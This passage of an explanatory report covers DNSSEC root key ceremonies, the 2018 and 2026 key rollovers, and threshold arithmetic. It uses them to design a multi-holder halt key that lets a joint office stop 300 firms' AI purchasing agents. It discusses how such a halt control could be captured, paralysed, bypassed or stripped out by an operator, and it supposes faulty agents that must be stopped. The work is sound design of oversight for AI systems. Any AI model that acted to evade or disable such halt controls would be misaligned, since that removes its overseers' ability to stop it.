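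5. The administrator loads Verisign's request, and the computer displays its hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. The participants check that the file is genuine.
6. The HSM signs the keys, and the administrator copies the signatures onto portable media for Verisign.
7. The staff switch off the HSM. They put the equipment and credentials into new sealed bags, which the participants sign, and lock everything away again.

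The check in the fifth step protects against a substituted file. Without it, if an intruder had replaced one of Verisign's keys with their own, the officers would follow every rule and still certify the intruder's key. A Verisign representative whom the participants know can read out the hash of the original file, in person or over a loudspeaker phone. If it differs from the hash of the file at the ceremony, the files differ. The signing software can also check the request against the previous one.

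The PIN adds almost no secrecy because IANA's published policy sets it to 11223344 for every smart card. Security depends on who can physically reach the cards and the HSM, so anyone with an HSM and three cards could use the key.

PTI broadcasts the ceremonies live, and the public can apply for the few observers' places in the room (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 59*). Afterwards PTI publishes the records. For the ceremony of April 2020, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) includes the script with handwritten notes, recordings from three cameras, the logs of the HSM and the signing computer, and a copy of that computer's operating system, which an outsider can check against its published hash.

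### Signatures that last for 21 days

PTI usually holds four ceremonies a year, alternating between the sites, and each ceremony produces signatures for one quarter. The quarter is divided into nine slots of about ten days, and the HSM makes a separate signature for each slot. No signature may be valid for longer than 21 days. Consecutive signatures therefore overlap by about 11 days, which leaves time to fix a problem with publication.

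The short validity also limits the damage from a stolen Zone Signing Key. If PTI and Verisign stop publishing signatures for that key, the last signature soon expires and resolvers reject the key. The drawback is that if PTI failed to hold ceremonies for long enough, the signatures would run out and resolvers that check DNSSEC would reject the root's answers. An authority that halts agents could similarly stop them by letting their permission to run expire.

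PTI schedules each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter it covers begins. If the participants discovered at a ceremony that the KSK was permanently lost, PTI would have 48 hours to create a new one, and resolver operators would have at least 30 days to install it. A resolver whose operator missed the deadline would stop working.

The ceremony is slow by design. IANA's policy requires PTI to be able to hold one at 30 days' notice, and the timetable for the April 2020 ceremony allowed four and a half hours. The joint office of the 300 firms could use such a ceremony to create its halt key or appoint a new holder, but the process is too slow to stop faulty purchasing agents within ten minutes.

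### A quorum around a whole key

The KSK exists whole inside the HSM, which makes an ordinary RSA signature by itself. The three officers only control access to the key. The ceremony is often described as if each officer held a piece of it, but this is not threshold signing. Of the three mechanisms open to the joint office, the ceremony is closest to an approval rule with the key in an HSM.

The difference matters if the HSM has a flaw. An attacker who extracted the key from one device could sign anything without any officer's help. With threshold signing, the attacker would have to break into three devices. PTI also keeps the same key in several HSMs so that one failed device does not stop a ceremony, but each HSM is another device from which someone might extract the key.

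Only the backup uses secret sharing. PTI stores encrypted copies of the KSK in the equipment safes. The key that decrypts them is divided into seven shares, any five of which can recover it. Seven other volunteers, the Recovery Key Share Holders, keep these shares in sealed bags, usually in bank deposit boxes near their homes or workplaces. Once a year, each must prove that they still have their share. A thief would need an encrypted copy from one of the safes and five shares from around the world. The higher threshold makes theft harder, but PTI could not recover the backup if three shares were lost.

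The root's designers could have divided the authority further. In 2008, the US government consulted the public about how to sign the root. One proposal was to divide the KSK among N organisations, called root key operators, so that any M of them could use it together. No single organisation could have used the key alone, even if all its staff cooperated. The arrangement adopted in 2010 instead gave ICANN the key, the buildings and the safes, and gave outside officers the keys to boxes inside those safes. This is simpler to run, because one organisation can schedule the ceremonies and repair the equipment, but the officers depend on ICANN's locks.

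### When the officers cannot come

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) gives PTI a way to sign without the officers. If too few can attend, PTI first looks for another date. If the signatures would expire before then, it asks the officers to send their deposit-box keys by courier in tamper-evident packaging. If the keys can't arrive in time, staff may drill the boxes open, but they must film the event and produce signed statements of what happened. Once enough officers can travel again, PTI holds an extra ceremony with them and hands out new keys.

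If neither site is usable, PTI creates a temporary KSK in an HSM somewhere else. This is a weaker bypass than drilling the boxes, which gives access to a key that every resolver already trusts. Resolver operators would have to install the temporary key before their resolvers trusted it, which gives thousands of people outside ICANN a chance to ask questions.

PTI's practice statement permits further departures from the normal controls after a disaster. The departures must be limited to what the signing requires, and PTI's management must approve, document and announce them. The committee that maintains these rules consists of representatives of PTI and ICANN, so the officers have no formal veto over an exception.

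### The jammed safe

PTI had to improvise twice in 2020. The 40th ceremony was due to start in El Segundo on February 12. During routine maintenance the day before, staff found they could not open one of the safes. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) attributed the failure to a malfunctioning security mechanism and said the contents were not at risk.

Davies, PTI's president, considered moving the ceremony to Culpeper, which has a complete set of equipment. The Register (2020) reported that PTI instead briefed the community representatives on its plan and had a locksmith drill out the lock. The work began on a Friday morning and continued into Saturday. Davies then announced that the safe was open and a new lock was being installed (Davies, 2020, *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*). The ceremony took place on February 16 UTC, a little over three days late.

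The delay did no harm, because the new signatures were for the quarter that began on April 1, more than six weeks later. Dishonest or absent officers did not cause it. Simple calculations of how many holders are likely to respond leave out failures like this one, where everyone is willing to act but a broken lock keeps them from reaching the key. A halt office with the same fault could not have stopped anything for three days, unless it had a second site ready to act.

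### The pandemic ceremony

The 41st ceremony was due in Culpeper on April 23, 2020, but by March travel restrictions had made it doubtful that three officers could get there. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that ICANN had spread the representatives around the world to reduce risk, which now made a normal ceremony very hard to hold. On March 31, Davies (2020) wrote in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that some participants had withdrawn and that PTI was not highly confident of reaching its normal quorums.

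Without the ceremony, DNSSEC checks would have begun to fail in July, Domain Incite reported. ICANN's last resort was to ask resolver operators everywhere to switch off the checks at short notice, with a high risk of widespread outages.

PTI moved the ceremony to El Segundo, near its own staff. Each site has its own seven officers, so the move brought in a different group. According to IANA's list, the officers then serving at El Segundo were one each from Tanzania, Russia, Portugal, Iceland and Mauritius, and two from Uruguay. Four officers sent their deposit-box keys to PTI, and staff members stood in for them at the ceremony, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). Nobody had to drill open a deposit box. Because the officers chose to hand over their keys, the bypass still required a quorum to consent, but those officers did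 not have to attend.

The HSM also produced signatures for three quarters, much more than usual and enough to last until the end of March 2021. Under the normal rules, no signature may expire more than 180 days in the future. Sixteen days before the ceremony, on April 7, PTI had amended its policy and its disaster procedure to allow extra signatures that it would hold back until they came within that limit. On November 16, the manager of PTI's cryptographic keys announced that PTI had sent Verisign the last batch (Pavez, 2020).

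Signing in advance reduces the risk that PTI will be unable to sign when it needs to, but the stored signatures can be stolen. It also commits PTI to certifying particular keys months ahead, before it knows whether any of them will be compromised. PTI therefore has to protect the stored signatures almost as carefully as the HSM.

PTI repeated the method at the 42nd ceremony in February 2021. Pavez (2020) had announced that seven local staff would attend and that the HSM would again generate signatures for three quarters. As a result, PTI held only two ceremonies, instead of the usual six or so, in the 20 months between the jammed safe and the 43rd ceremony in October 2021, and the root had valid signatures throughout.

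### Is the quorum a barrier?

The plan for the 41st ceremony led DNS engineers to argue about what the officers are for. Sergey Myasoedov wrote that opening the boxes without the officers would "shatter confidence" in the system of community representatives. Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, replied that PTI might have no choice, and asked what would best make up for the officers' absence.

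Another participant in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* asked how anyone could prove that nothing bad had happened after the cameras were turned off. PTI's staff would still have the keys to the boxes. They could put numbered seals over the locks and sign them on camera, but they could also replace the seals later and sign again. Security would then depend on the seals and on the honesty of the staff, whom the officers were supposed to check.

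The quorum is a real barrier to a single thief or dishonest employee, who would need two safe combinations, an escort, a guard key and three officers' keys. If PTI and ICANN acted together as organisations, it would mainly make misuse visible. Their own people control the rooms, the safes and the guard keys, and the PIN is public. The officers can refuse to take part, but they can't stop the staff from using a drill in place of the officers' keys.

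IANA's policy is consistent with this reading, as it calls "undetected theft, tampering, or unauthorized use" of the key completely unacceptable. Forcing a box open damages the lock and breaks the seal, and the sites record all entries on video. However, an officer might not see the damage until the next ceremony at that site, normally about six months later. PTI also keeps the recordings and logs, so the evidence is most useful against people who cannot also control those records.

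If PTI could not act without the officers, the absence of five of the seven at each site would leave too few to hold a ceremony, and after some weeks or months DNSSEC checks would fail across the internet. Because PTI can bypass the officers, no group of them can cause that outcome, whether by accident or on purpose. To guard better against such paralysis, the designers accepted a weaker defence against capture by the operator.

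This trade-off suits the DNS root better than it would suit a halt key. A forger who misused the KSK would probably want to keep intercepting traffic unnoticed, so the threat of discovery is a strong deterrent. Someone who wrongly halted 300 firms' purchasing agents would expect the firms to notice within minutes, and might not care. Film of a drilled deposit box would help identify the culprits, but the hospitals would already have missed their deliveries. The joint office could allow the bypass for halts, which are easier to reverse, but not for restarts.

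### Audits and the record to 2026

An accounting firm independent of PTI, ICANN and Verisign audits the KSK operation every year. It examines the physical controls, the handling of keys and whether PTI follows its published practices. PTI publishes the report. If the auditors find a serious deficiency, PTI's management decides on the remedy with their input. If the deficiency puts the key in immediate danger, management must draw up a plan within 30 days.

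IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists 62 ceremonies up to August 2026, with the 63rd scheduled for November 12. They cover every quarter from the spring of 2013 to the end of 2026, including those affected by the jammed safe and the pandemic. This is good evidence that a quorum of volunteers from many countries can keep a critical key in regular use, at least when it has months to prepare and a bypass in reserve.

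PTI also plans for faults during a ceremony, such as failures of hardware, software, credentials or safes. The administrator decides what to do after consulting the internal witness, and PTI treats each fault as an incident. An officer who attended the 57th ceremony in April 2025 called it a regular signing in LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, but said the participants had to prepare for emergencies because PTI was replacing the KSK. A halt office would need similar rules for a failed card or device, because its holders would have much less time to decide how to respond.

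The record is weaker evidence that nobody has stolen the key. Nobody has publicly reported a misuse of the KSK since 2010, but no known attempt by the operator to misuse it has tested the ceremonies. Auditors can check that the seals, logs and recordings agree, but they can't prove that nobody has copied the key, because a signature made with a copy would look the same as one made in El Segundo.

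## Replacing a key that everyone trusts: the 2018 and 2026 rollovers

If PTI suspected that someone had copied the KSK, it would have to create a new key, since replacing the locks and officers would not help. Every resolver would then need the new public half as its trust anchor. Engineers call this a rollover. ICANN can't update the resolvers itself because they belong to internet providers, companies and individuals around the world, and it has no list of them.

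ICANN has rolled the root key over twice, in October 2018 and October 2026. Both were easy cases because ICANN planned them years ahead and there was no sign that anyone had stolen the old keys.

### How the old key introduces the new one

Most resolver software can update its trust anchor automatically, using a method known as RFC 5011, which StJohns (2007), in *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors*, set out. The old key vouches for the new one:

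1. The operator adds the new public key to the list of keys that the root publishes, and signs the list with the old key.
2. Each resolver checks the signature and starts a 30-day timer. It has to keep fetching the list, which for the root means at least once a day. If it receives a validly signed list without the new key, it resets the timer.
3. After the 30 days, the resolver fetches the list again. If the new key is still there, the resolver adds it to its trust anchors. Once enough resolvers have done this, the operator can switch to signing with the new key.
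4. Later, the operator marks the old key as revoked and signs the list with both keys. A resolver that sees the mark stops trusting the old key immediately and permanently.

The wait gives the operator time to respond if a key is stolen. Suppose resolvers trust two keys, A and B, and someone steals B. The thief can sign a list that includes a third key of their own, but resolvers won't trust that key for 30 days. In that time the operator can revoke B and use A, which is still safe, to introduce a replacement.

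Under RFC 5011, revoking a key requires a signature from that key, and a resolver keeps trusting a key that disappears from the list until it receives a signed revocation. Otherwise, a thief who has key B could remove key A by publishing a list without it.

### When a thief has the only key

StJohns's method works as long as at least one trusted key is safe. But resolvers trusted only one root key for about 13 of the first 16 years, from 2010 to August 2017 and again from January 2019 to February 2025.

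Suppose a thief had copied the key during one of those periods and could also intercept the traffic of one internet provider's resolver. On March 1 the thief starts sending the resolver a false list that includes the thief's own key and is signed with the stolen one. The signature passes the resolver's check just as ICANN's would. If the thief blocks every genuine list, the resolver accepts the thief's key at the end of the month. ICANN can still revoke the stolen key, but not the new one, because only the thief has its private half. The resolver will trust the new key until the provider deletes it by hand.

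ICANN would have trouble getting its own replacement accepted. Resolvers would trust it only after seeing it for 30 days in lists signed with the stolen key, and any resolver that received one of the thief's lists without the replacement would start counting again. ICANN could instead revoke the stolen key at once, but that would also cancel the replacement's timer and leave resolvers with no trust anchor. StJohns specifies that a resolver without one treats the root as unsigned, so it accepts answers without checking them. The thief could cause the same result, since a revocation needs only the stolen key.

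StJohns concludes that if every trusted key is compromised, someone has to update all the resolvers manually or through another channel. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* provides one such channel by offering the current keys as a file with a separate signature, and many software makers provide another by shipping the keys with their updates. Both routes work without the compromised keys, but their speed depends on how soon the resolvers' owners install the new ones.

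Dividing a key among several holders makes this situation less likely but does not repair it, because refreshing the shares leaves the same public key on every machine.

StJohns's remedy is a standby key that resolvers already trust but the operator doesn't use for routine signing. Its private half can therefore stay in a safe or be split among many people. If someone steals the active key, the operator revokes it and starts signing with the standby key the same day.

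### The postponement of 2017

When ICANN first signed the root in 2010, it expected to replace the key after five years. Planning began in 2013, paused while the US government gave up its oversight of IANA, and resumed in 2015. *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) follows the process from the first appearance of the new key to the removal of the old one. A resolver without the right trust anchor rejects the root's answers, so in the planners' worst case, up to 13% of internet users would have been unable to look up any domain name.

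ICANN created the new key, KSK-2017, in October 2016. It published the key in the root zone on July 11, 2017, and planned to start signing with it on October 11. The 30-day timers would run out in August, but ICANN had no established way to find out how many resolvers had learned the key.

Duane Wessels, an engineer at Verisign, had been working on this gap since late 2015. His proposal became RFC 8145 in April 2017. Resolvers that follow it send the root servers regular queries listing the identification numbers of the keys they trust. Wessels wrote in CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017) that he had thought it probably came too late to affect the first rollover. But the makers of resolver software adopted it quickly, and by September about 1,300 addresses a day were sending these queries to the two root servers that Verisign runs.

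About 8% of those addresses still reported only the old key after the timers had run out, and the share did not shrink. On September 27, two weeks before the planned date, ICANN postponed the rollover. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) gives "confusing signals" as the reason. Wessels and Arends (2026) recall in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that some resolvers reported keys the root had never used. Others reported both keys at one moment and only the old one at the next, which can happen when several machines share an address.

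By early 2018 the share of addresses reporting only the old key had risen well above 8%, and many of them sent a single signal and almost nothing else. Müller and colleagues compared the signals with all the queries that reached another root server over four weeks in March, and narrowed the list to 6,702 addresses that had sent one signal and fewer than ten other queries. Apart from the signals and routine requests for root data, these addresses most often asked for two domains belonging to one VPN provider.

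The provider's Android app contained a DNS program and a file with only the old key, so at the root servers, each phone running the app could look like another resolver that had missed the update. The provider fixed its products after the researchers contacted it in April, and by mid-year the share had fallen back to about 8%.

This was the same level that had made ICANN stop in 2017, but its estimate of how many people were behind those addresses had changed. RFC 8145 does not indicate whether a resolver serves one laptop or a million customers, and further research suggested that the rollover would harm few users. ICANN's board approved the new date in September 2018.

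### The change of October 2018

ICANN began signing with the new key at 16:00 UTC on October 11, 2018. The effects took two days to spread, because resolvers may keep a copy of the root's key list for 48 hours. Müller and colleagues tracked this with about 10,000 small measuring devices that volunteers host on their networks. Within an hour, 7% of the resolvers they could see had the new list, and after 16 hours more than half did. One large European internet provider had deliberately fetched a fresh copy of the old list just before the change, so that it could see how the change affected others first.

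Out of 35,719 resolver addresses, 970 went from checking signatures correctly to failing in the following 56 hours. Another 747 stopped checking. Some of these changes may have had other causes, so the researchers looked for resolvers that had also begun requesting the root's keys unusually often, a typical symptom of a missing trust anchor. They found 359. Of these, 218 returned to normal within an hour, and 138 took longer, typically more than a day and a half. The other three had not recovered when the measurements ended.

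Two internet providers, eir in Ireland and Consolidated Communications in Vermont, had outages at about this time. *Root Zone KSK Rollover update*, by Roy Arends of ICANN, lists both outages as possible results of the rollover. The evidence for eir is fairly strong. Its resolvers began sending more queries for the root's keys on October 12 and returned to normal after three days, and one measuring device on its network switched to a public resolver in the meantime. For Consolidated Communications, the evidence is mainly the timing. ICANN knew of fewer than ten other reports of trouble, mostly from individual administrators with minor problems.

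Four days after the change, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported that no significant number of users appeared to have suffered lasting harm. None of the problems had come near the threshold for going back to the old key. In its March 2019 review, ICANN called the rollover "an overwhelming success". Müller and colleagues largely agreed with regard to ordinary users, but found more trouble in what happened afterwards.

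### A billion queries and a key that came back

Before the rollover, Verisign's two root servers received about 15 million requests a day for the root's keys. Afterwards they received about 75 million. ICANN revoked the old key on January 11, 2019, and within 24 hours the number passed 200 million. By March it was more than a billion a day. According to Verisign's *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2019), this was 75 times the level before the rollover and about 7% of all traffic at its root servers. ICANN removed the revoked key from the root's list of keys on March 22, as planned, and the number of requests fell almost at once.

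None of the plans covered this. Müller and colleagues traced some of the traffic to eight addresses at an American university, where virtual machines from a class exercise on DNS were still running. They rebuilt the setup with BIND, a widely used resolver program, and gave it only the old key. In 20 identical runs, it sometimes behaved normally and sometimes sent a burst of requests for every query it received. They suspected two separate bugs, and guessed that so few owners noticed because a second resolver was serving users while the broken one kept sending requests.

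By the end of July 2019, months after the old key was revoked, almost 39% of the addresses that sent signals reported trusting it again. Part of the cause was Ubuntu, a popular operating system, whose long-term version at the time shipped with both keys. A machine installed after March 22 never received the revocation, because ICANN had stopped publishing it. BIND did not report the old key in this situation but kept it on disk, and the researchers expected BIND to trust the key again if it ever reappeared in the root's list.

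The returning key was harmless only because ICANN had retired it on schedule and destroyed every copy. If ICANN had revoked it because someone had stolen it, every fresh installation would have given the thief another resolver to deceive. Müller and colleagues therefore advised that after a theft the operator should keep publishing the revocation until it is reasonably certain that systems have dropped the key. That could take a long time, since Wessels and Arends report that about 3.5% of signalling resolvers still held the 2010 key in July 2026, seven years after its revocation.

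### The rollover of October 2026

ICANN originally planned to replace the key every three years. The pandemic disrupted its ceremonies, and ICANN abandoned a key it created in 2023 because the manufacturer of the HSMs that held the key was about to stop supporting them. ICANN bought HSMs from another manufacturer and created KSK-2024 in them.

| Step | First rollover | Second rollover |
|---|---|---|
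| New key created | October 27, 2016 | April 26, 2024 |
| New key first in the root zone | July 11, 2017 | January 11, 2025 |
| Planned date of the change | October 11, 2017 | October 11, 2026 |
| Actual date of the change | October 11, 2018 | October 11, 2026 |
| Time between publication and change | 15 months | 21 months |
| Old key revoked | January 11, 2019 | Due January 11, 2027 |

The 21 months gave slow owners time to update and gave the root a standby key. If someone had stolen the 2017 key after February 2025, ICANN could have switched early, and most resolvers would have followed. Müller and colleagues had recommended keeping a standby key permanently, because the unplanned year's delay before the first rollover had shown that a second key on the list did no harm. The standby key would be a better safeguard if it didn't depend on the same organisation, buildings and officers as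 the active key.

By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that send RFC 8145 signals trusted the new key. Geoff Huston of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, counts users instead of resolvers, using small tests in online advertisements that run in people's browsers. *Rolling the Root Key* (Huston, 2026) reports that by this measure, in April, under 20% of the users behind resolvers that check signatures appeared to have one that trusted the new key.

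Huston's tests use KSK Sentinel, which became a standard in December 2018, too late for the first rollover. The browser looks up a name that contains the number of a key. A resolver that supports Sentinel answers normally if it trusts that key and returns an error if it doesn't. A second name gets the opposite response. If one lookup succeeds and the other fails, he can tell whether the resolver trusts the key, without access to the resolver or help from its owner.

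Resolvers also return this error for almost any other failure. A computer that receives it usually tries its next resolver, and if that resolver doesn't support Sentinel, it answers normally and spoils the test. The browser may also close the advertisement before all the tests have run. When Huston added one more test on April 20, the share of users who seemed to have the new key fell from 17% to 12%, although nothing about their resolvers had changed. Only 7% gave a clear sign of not having it, so the test was inconclusive for most users.

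Huston himself thought the low figure was improbable. A DNS query leaves no trace of the resolvers it passed through, so he could not tell which ones were causing the confusion. Six months before the change, the two available methods gave results that differed by a factor of about five, and neither could measure how many people would lose service.

ICANN made the change at 14:00 UTC on October 11. Four days later it announced that the rollover had gone as planned and that it was investigating reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice by Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

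Outage reports can miss a lasting drop in checking after a rollover. APNIC's *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018) explains that Sentinel is for predicting a rollover's effects, while counting the users behind checking resolvers helps to measure them afterwards. In *Measuring the KSK Roll*, Huston (2018) found networks where checking fell during the first rollover and did not fully recover, possibly because their operators switched off the checks to restore service. Switching them off lets customers load websites again, but nothing on the screen shows that forged answers would now load as well.

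### A new algorithm by about 2030

ICANN plans to revoke the 2017 key on January 11, 2027. Resolvers will then depend on a single root key again until they accept another. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules the deletion of the 2017 key for April 29 and the creation of the next key for April 30.

The next change, replacing the root's signature algorithm, will be harder. The root has used RSA since 2010, and ICANN intends to switch to ECDSA, which has much shorter signatures and is now more common among signed domains. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) describes a process that starts in the second quarter of 2027 and takes about three years. For roughly two of those years, the root will publish both RSA and ECDSA keys and signatures.

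Two sets of signatures make DNS answers larger, and some networks handle large answers badly. ICANN will therefore temporarily shorten Verisign's RSA signing keys from 2,048 bits to 1,536. Several people objected that this makes the keys easier to break. ICANN replied that each key is exposed for only about 110 days, which is too short for an attack with current capabilities. Its security advisory committee agreed, but wanted an independent estimate of what such an attack would cost.

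The committee also asked why the overlap should last two years when the timer in RFC 5011 takes 30 days. ICANN answered that some owners enter trust anchors by hand or wait for a manufacturer's update, which can take months or years. The committee suggested ending the overlap once the signals indicated that enough resolvers were ready. ICANN still preferred a fixed schedule after nine years of telemetry, because the signals had been too unstable during the first rollover to support such a decision.

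Michael StJohns, who wrote RFC 5011, argued that ICANN should publish the revocation for two or three times the planned 70 days. ICANN kept the 70 days because a resolver needs to receive the revocation only once, but said it might adjust the timing after watching the revocation in January. That reasoning covers resolvers running at the time but not machines installed later from old software, which is how the 2010 key came back.

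The consultation drew only 12 responses, and ICANN noted that it had heard little from the people who write and run resolvers, who will have to make the change work. They may later have to change algorithms again, because ECDSA, like RSA, is vulnerable to quantum computers. Huston points out that the root's first two keys each served for about eight years, and that such long lifetimes bring the move to post-quantum algorithms closer.

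### Replacing a halt key

The 300 firms with purchasing agents have some advantages over the DNS. Their joint office knows who they are, and the contract that sets it up could oblige them to install a new key within a week. The office still couldn't safely retire the old key until the slowest firm had installed the new one. If it switched before a hospital's agents had the new key, those agents would ignore the next halt.

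A resolver with the wrong key fails visibly, and in 2018 most of the broken ones were working again within an hour. If the hospital's agent had the wrong key for halt orders, it would go on buying as usual, and nobody there would notice until somebody needed to stop it. The office would therefore need better information than ICANN has. It could require agents to report their trust anchors in signed messages. RFC 8145 signals are unsigned, and Müller and colleagues warn that an attacker could forge enough of them to make a rollover look dangerous. Even a signed report would not prove that the agent obeys the key. A harmless test order, signed with the new key and telling each agent to pause for a second, would be stronger evidence.

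The firms could avoid silent failures by using expiring permissions, which are signed permissions to run that lapse unless the office renews them. An agent with the wrong key would then reject the renewal and stop. This brings back the problem of October 2018, because a hospital that is running out of gloves has a strong reason to remove the check, and the agent would work normally without it. A DNS operator that removes the check exposes its own customers to forged answers, but a hospital that did so would expose the other 299 firms to an agent that only the hospital could stop.

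Old software is another hazard. Companies often run programs in containers, which start from a stored image and lose their changes when they shut down. Müller and colleagues found that some resolvers lost the new root key this way. Purchasing agents in containers could also lose a revocation and trust a stolen key again after each restart. To prevent this, each agent would have to fetch the current list of revoked keys before doing anything else, and the office would have to keep every stolen key on that list for as long as an old image might still exist.

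Copying the DNS would serve the firms worst if a key were stolen. With a 30-day timer, someone who had captured three of the five holders could halt and restart the network for a month before the agents accepted the replacement key. A shorter timer would speed up acceptance of the office's replacement, but also of any key the thief tried to add. The office would do better to install a standby key on every agent from the start, with different people holding its shares.

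It would also have to depart from RFC 5011 on revocation. Under its rule, only a signature from the captured key could revoke that key, and the two holders who were still honest would not have enough shares to sign. The standby key would therefore need the power to revoke the active one. StJohns had a good reason to withhold that power, since anyone who stole the standby key could use it to disable the office. The firms could reduce this risk by letting the standby key replace the active key but not halt or restart anything. Because they would use it perhaps once in a decade, they could also require more of its holders to agree than for a halt.

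## How many holders, and how many must agree

The joint office still has to choose how many holders to appoint (n) and how many of them must sign an order (k). Both choices depend on how likely an attacker is to gain control of a holder and how likely a holder is to respond in time. Nobody has measured either probability for the holders of a halt key, so every input below is an assumption. The arithmetic shows which assumptions matter most.

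### Two formulas

Suppose an attacker has a probability p of gaining control of any given holder during a fixed period, such as a year, and that the holders' fates are independent. The attacker can sign orders after gaining control of at least k holders. The probability of this kind of capture is

Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders from n. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026), a design in which AI agents change their beliefs only on validated evidence, uses the same sum as an upper limit on an attacker's chance of getting k validators to vouch for a false statement.

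Now suppose each holder has a probability a of being able to act in time. Paralysis occurs when fewer than k of them can, which has the probability

Σ C(n, j) × aʲ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up from j = 0 to j = k − 1.

Raising k removes terms from the first sum and adds terms to the second, so it always makes capture less likely and paralysis more likely. Appointing more holders without changing k has the opposite effect.

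### Seven holders, by day and by night

Suppose the office appoints seven holders, each with a 5% chance of falling under an attacker's control and an 80% chance of responding in time. The seven holders and the 5% follow the design of the DNS root ceremony, but the 80% has no such precedent. Kolkman (2015), in *My View Of The DNSSEC Root Key Signing Ceremony*, quotes a colleague's remark that the 5% rate is formally in the specification. It is a planning figure, not a count of dishonest officers.

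| Signatures required (k) | Capture, if p = 5% | Paralysis, if a = 80% | Paralysis, if a = 40% | Holders who can block a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.001% | 2.8% | 7 |
| 2 | 4.4% | 0.04% | 16% | 6 |
| 3 | 0.38% | 0.47% | 42% | 5 |
| 4 | 0.02% | 3.3% | 71% | 4 |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 15% | 90% | 3 |

The capture figure for k = 3 is easy to check by hand. There are 35 ways to choose three holders from seven, so the chance that the attacker controls exactly three is 35 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁴, or 0.356%. The chance of controlling four or more adds 0.019%.

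If a halt requires three signatures, the probabilities of capture and paralysis are each below half a percent. Requiring five makes capture about 600 times less likely, but the office would miss about one in seven needed halts.

Fewer holders are likely to be available in an unannounced emergency at three in the morning. If only 40% of them can act within ten minutes, the chance of paralysis with three required signatures rises from about 0.5% to 42%. A quorum that suits scheduled ceremonies can therefore fail in an emergency.

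The DNS root's operators aim to have four of a site's seven officers at each ceremony, one more than the minimum, according to ICANN's *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014). If each invited officer has a 95% chance of arriving, inviting three would leave the ceremony short 14% of the time, and inviting four would leave it short 1.4% of the time.

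A halt office can't choose when emergencies happen, but it could keep four holders on call each night. If each had a 95% chance of answering, the chance of paralysis would fall from 42% to at most 1.4%. The office would have to keep the rota secret, because an attacker who knew it could delay a halt by stopping two of the four from answering.

The table is optimistic, partly because it counts every holder who is awake as willing to sign. A holder who works for the attacker would refuse to sign a needed halt. Each holder has a 76% chance of being both honest and awake (0.95 × 0.8). If only those holders sign, the daytime chance of a missed halt rises to 1.1% with three required signatures and to 22% with five.

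The table also covers only one period. If the 5% applies to each year, and nobody notices the attacker's gains, after three years the attacker has a 14% chance of controlling any given holder. The chance of capture with three signatures then rises from 0.38% to 6.5%. Refreshing the shares keeps this risk from building up, except where a holder has taken a bribe and receives each new share.

### Choosing k by the cost of each mistake

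Reducing the chance of capture may not be worth increasing the chance of paralysis, or the reverse. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) weighs two similar losses for a bitcoin owner, who is harder to rob but more likely to lose access to the money when many signatures are required. The model assumes that the owner's and the attacker's chances of success are independent, and that the owner loses as much by being locked out as by being robbed.

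For the joint office, the two mistakes may have very different costs. Suppose it faces one emergency a year. Its expected yearly loss is then the cost of a wrongful order times the chance of capture, plus the cost of a missed halt times the chance of paralysis. The value of k that makes this loss smallest for seven holders depends on the ratio of the costs:

| Assumed cost of a missed halt | Best k, if a = 80% | Best k, if a = 40% |
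|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the cost of a wrongful order | 4 | 3 |
| The same as a wrongful order | 3 | 2 |
| Ten times the cost of a wrongful order | 2 | 1 |

The bottom row fits halts if a false alarm would make a few of the firms' deliveries late and a missed halt could bankrupt some of the firms. The top row is a better fit for restarts, because an attacker who can restart faulty agents does more harm than a delay in restarting healthy ones. So the office has a reason to require fewer signatures for a halt than for a restart.

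Ray and Saraswathi find that making the keys either safer or easier for their owner to reach raises the best threshold. The binomial formulas give the same result for access. If the two mistakes are equally bad, raising the holders' availability from 80% to 95% raises the best k from three to four. But the formulas give the opposite result for safety, where lowering the attacker's chance of success against each holder from 5% to 1% lowers the best k from three to two.

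The difference comes from how each model defines "safer". Ray and Saraswathi define it as a steeper fall in the attacker's chances each time the threshold rises, which makes every extra signature more valuable. In the binomial model, safer holders make even a small quorum hard to capture, so extra signatures add little. The binomial version fits the office better, because locking up a holder's device protects it whatever k is. An office that improves its holders' security could therefore lower k to make halts faster, giving up some of the added protection.

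### How many bad holders a quorum can tolerate

A halt fails if n − k + 1 holders refuse to sign, because only k − 1 are left. Blocking a halt takes five holders under a 3-of-7 rule and three under a 5-of-7 rule. The capture formula, with n − k + 1 in place of k, gives the chance that an attacker controls enough holders to block a halt. That chance is 0.0006% under 3-of-7 and 0.38% under 5-of-7, so moving from three signatures to five exactly swaps the risk of a wrongful order with the risk of a blocked one. Holders could also block a halt without an attacker's involvement. Under 5-of-7, for example, three who fear a lawsuit could do so by staying silent.

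Engineers often leave probabilities aside and ask how many bad holders, f, a design can survive. The number of signatures required, k, must be greater than f, or the bad holders could sign an order by themselves. FROST's security rests on the same condition, which Connolly and colleagues state as an attacker controlling fewer signers than the threshold. The number of good holders, n − f, must also be at least k, or they could not sign without the bad ones. Together, these conditions require n to be at least 2f + 1. Tolerating two bad holders therefore takes five holders and three signatures, and tolerating three takes seven holders and four signatures.

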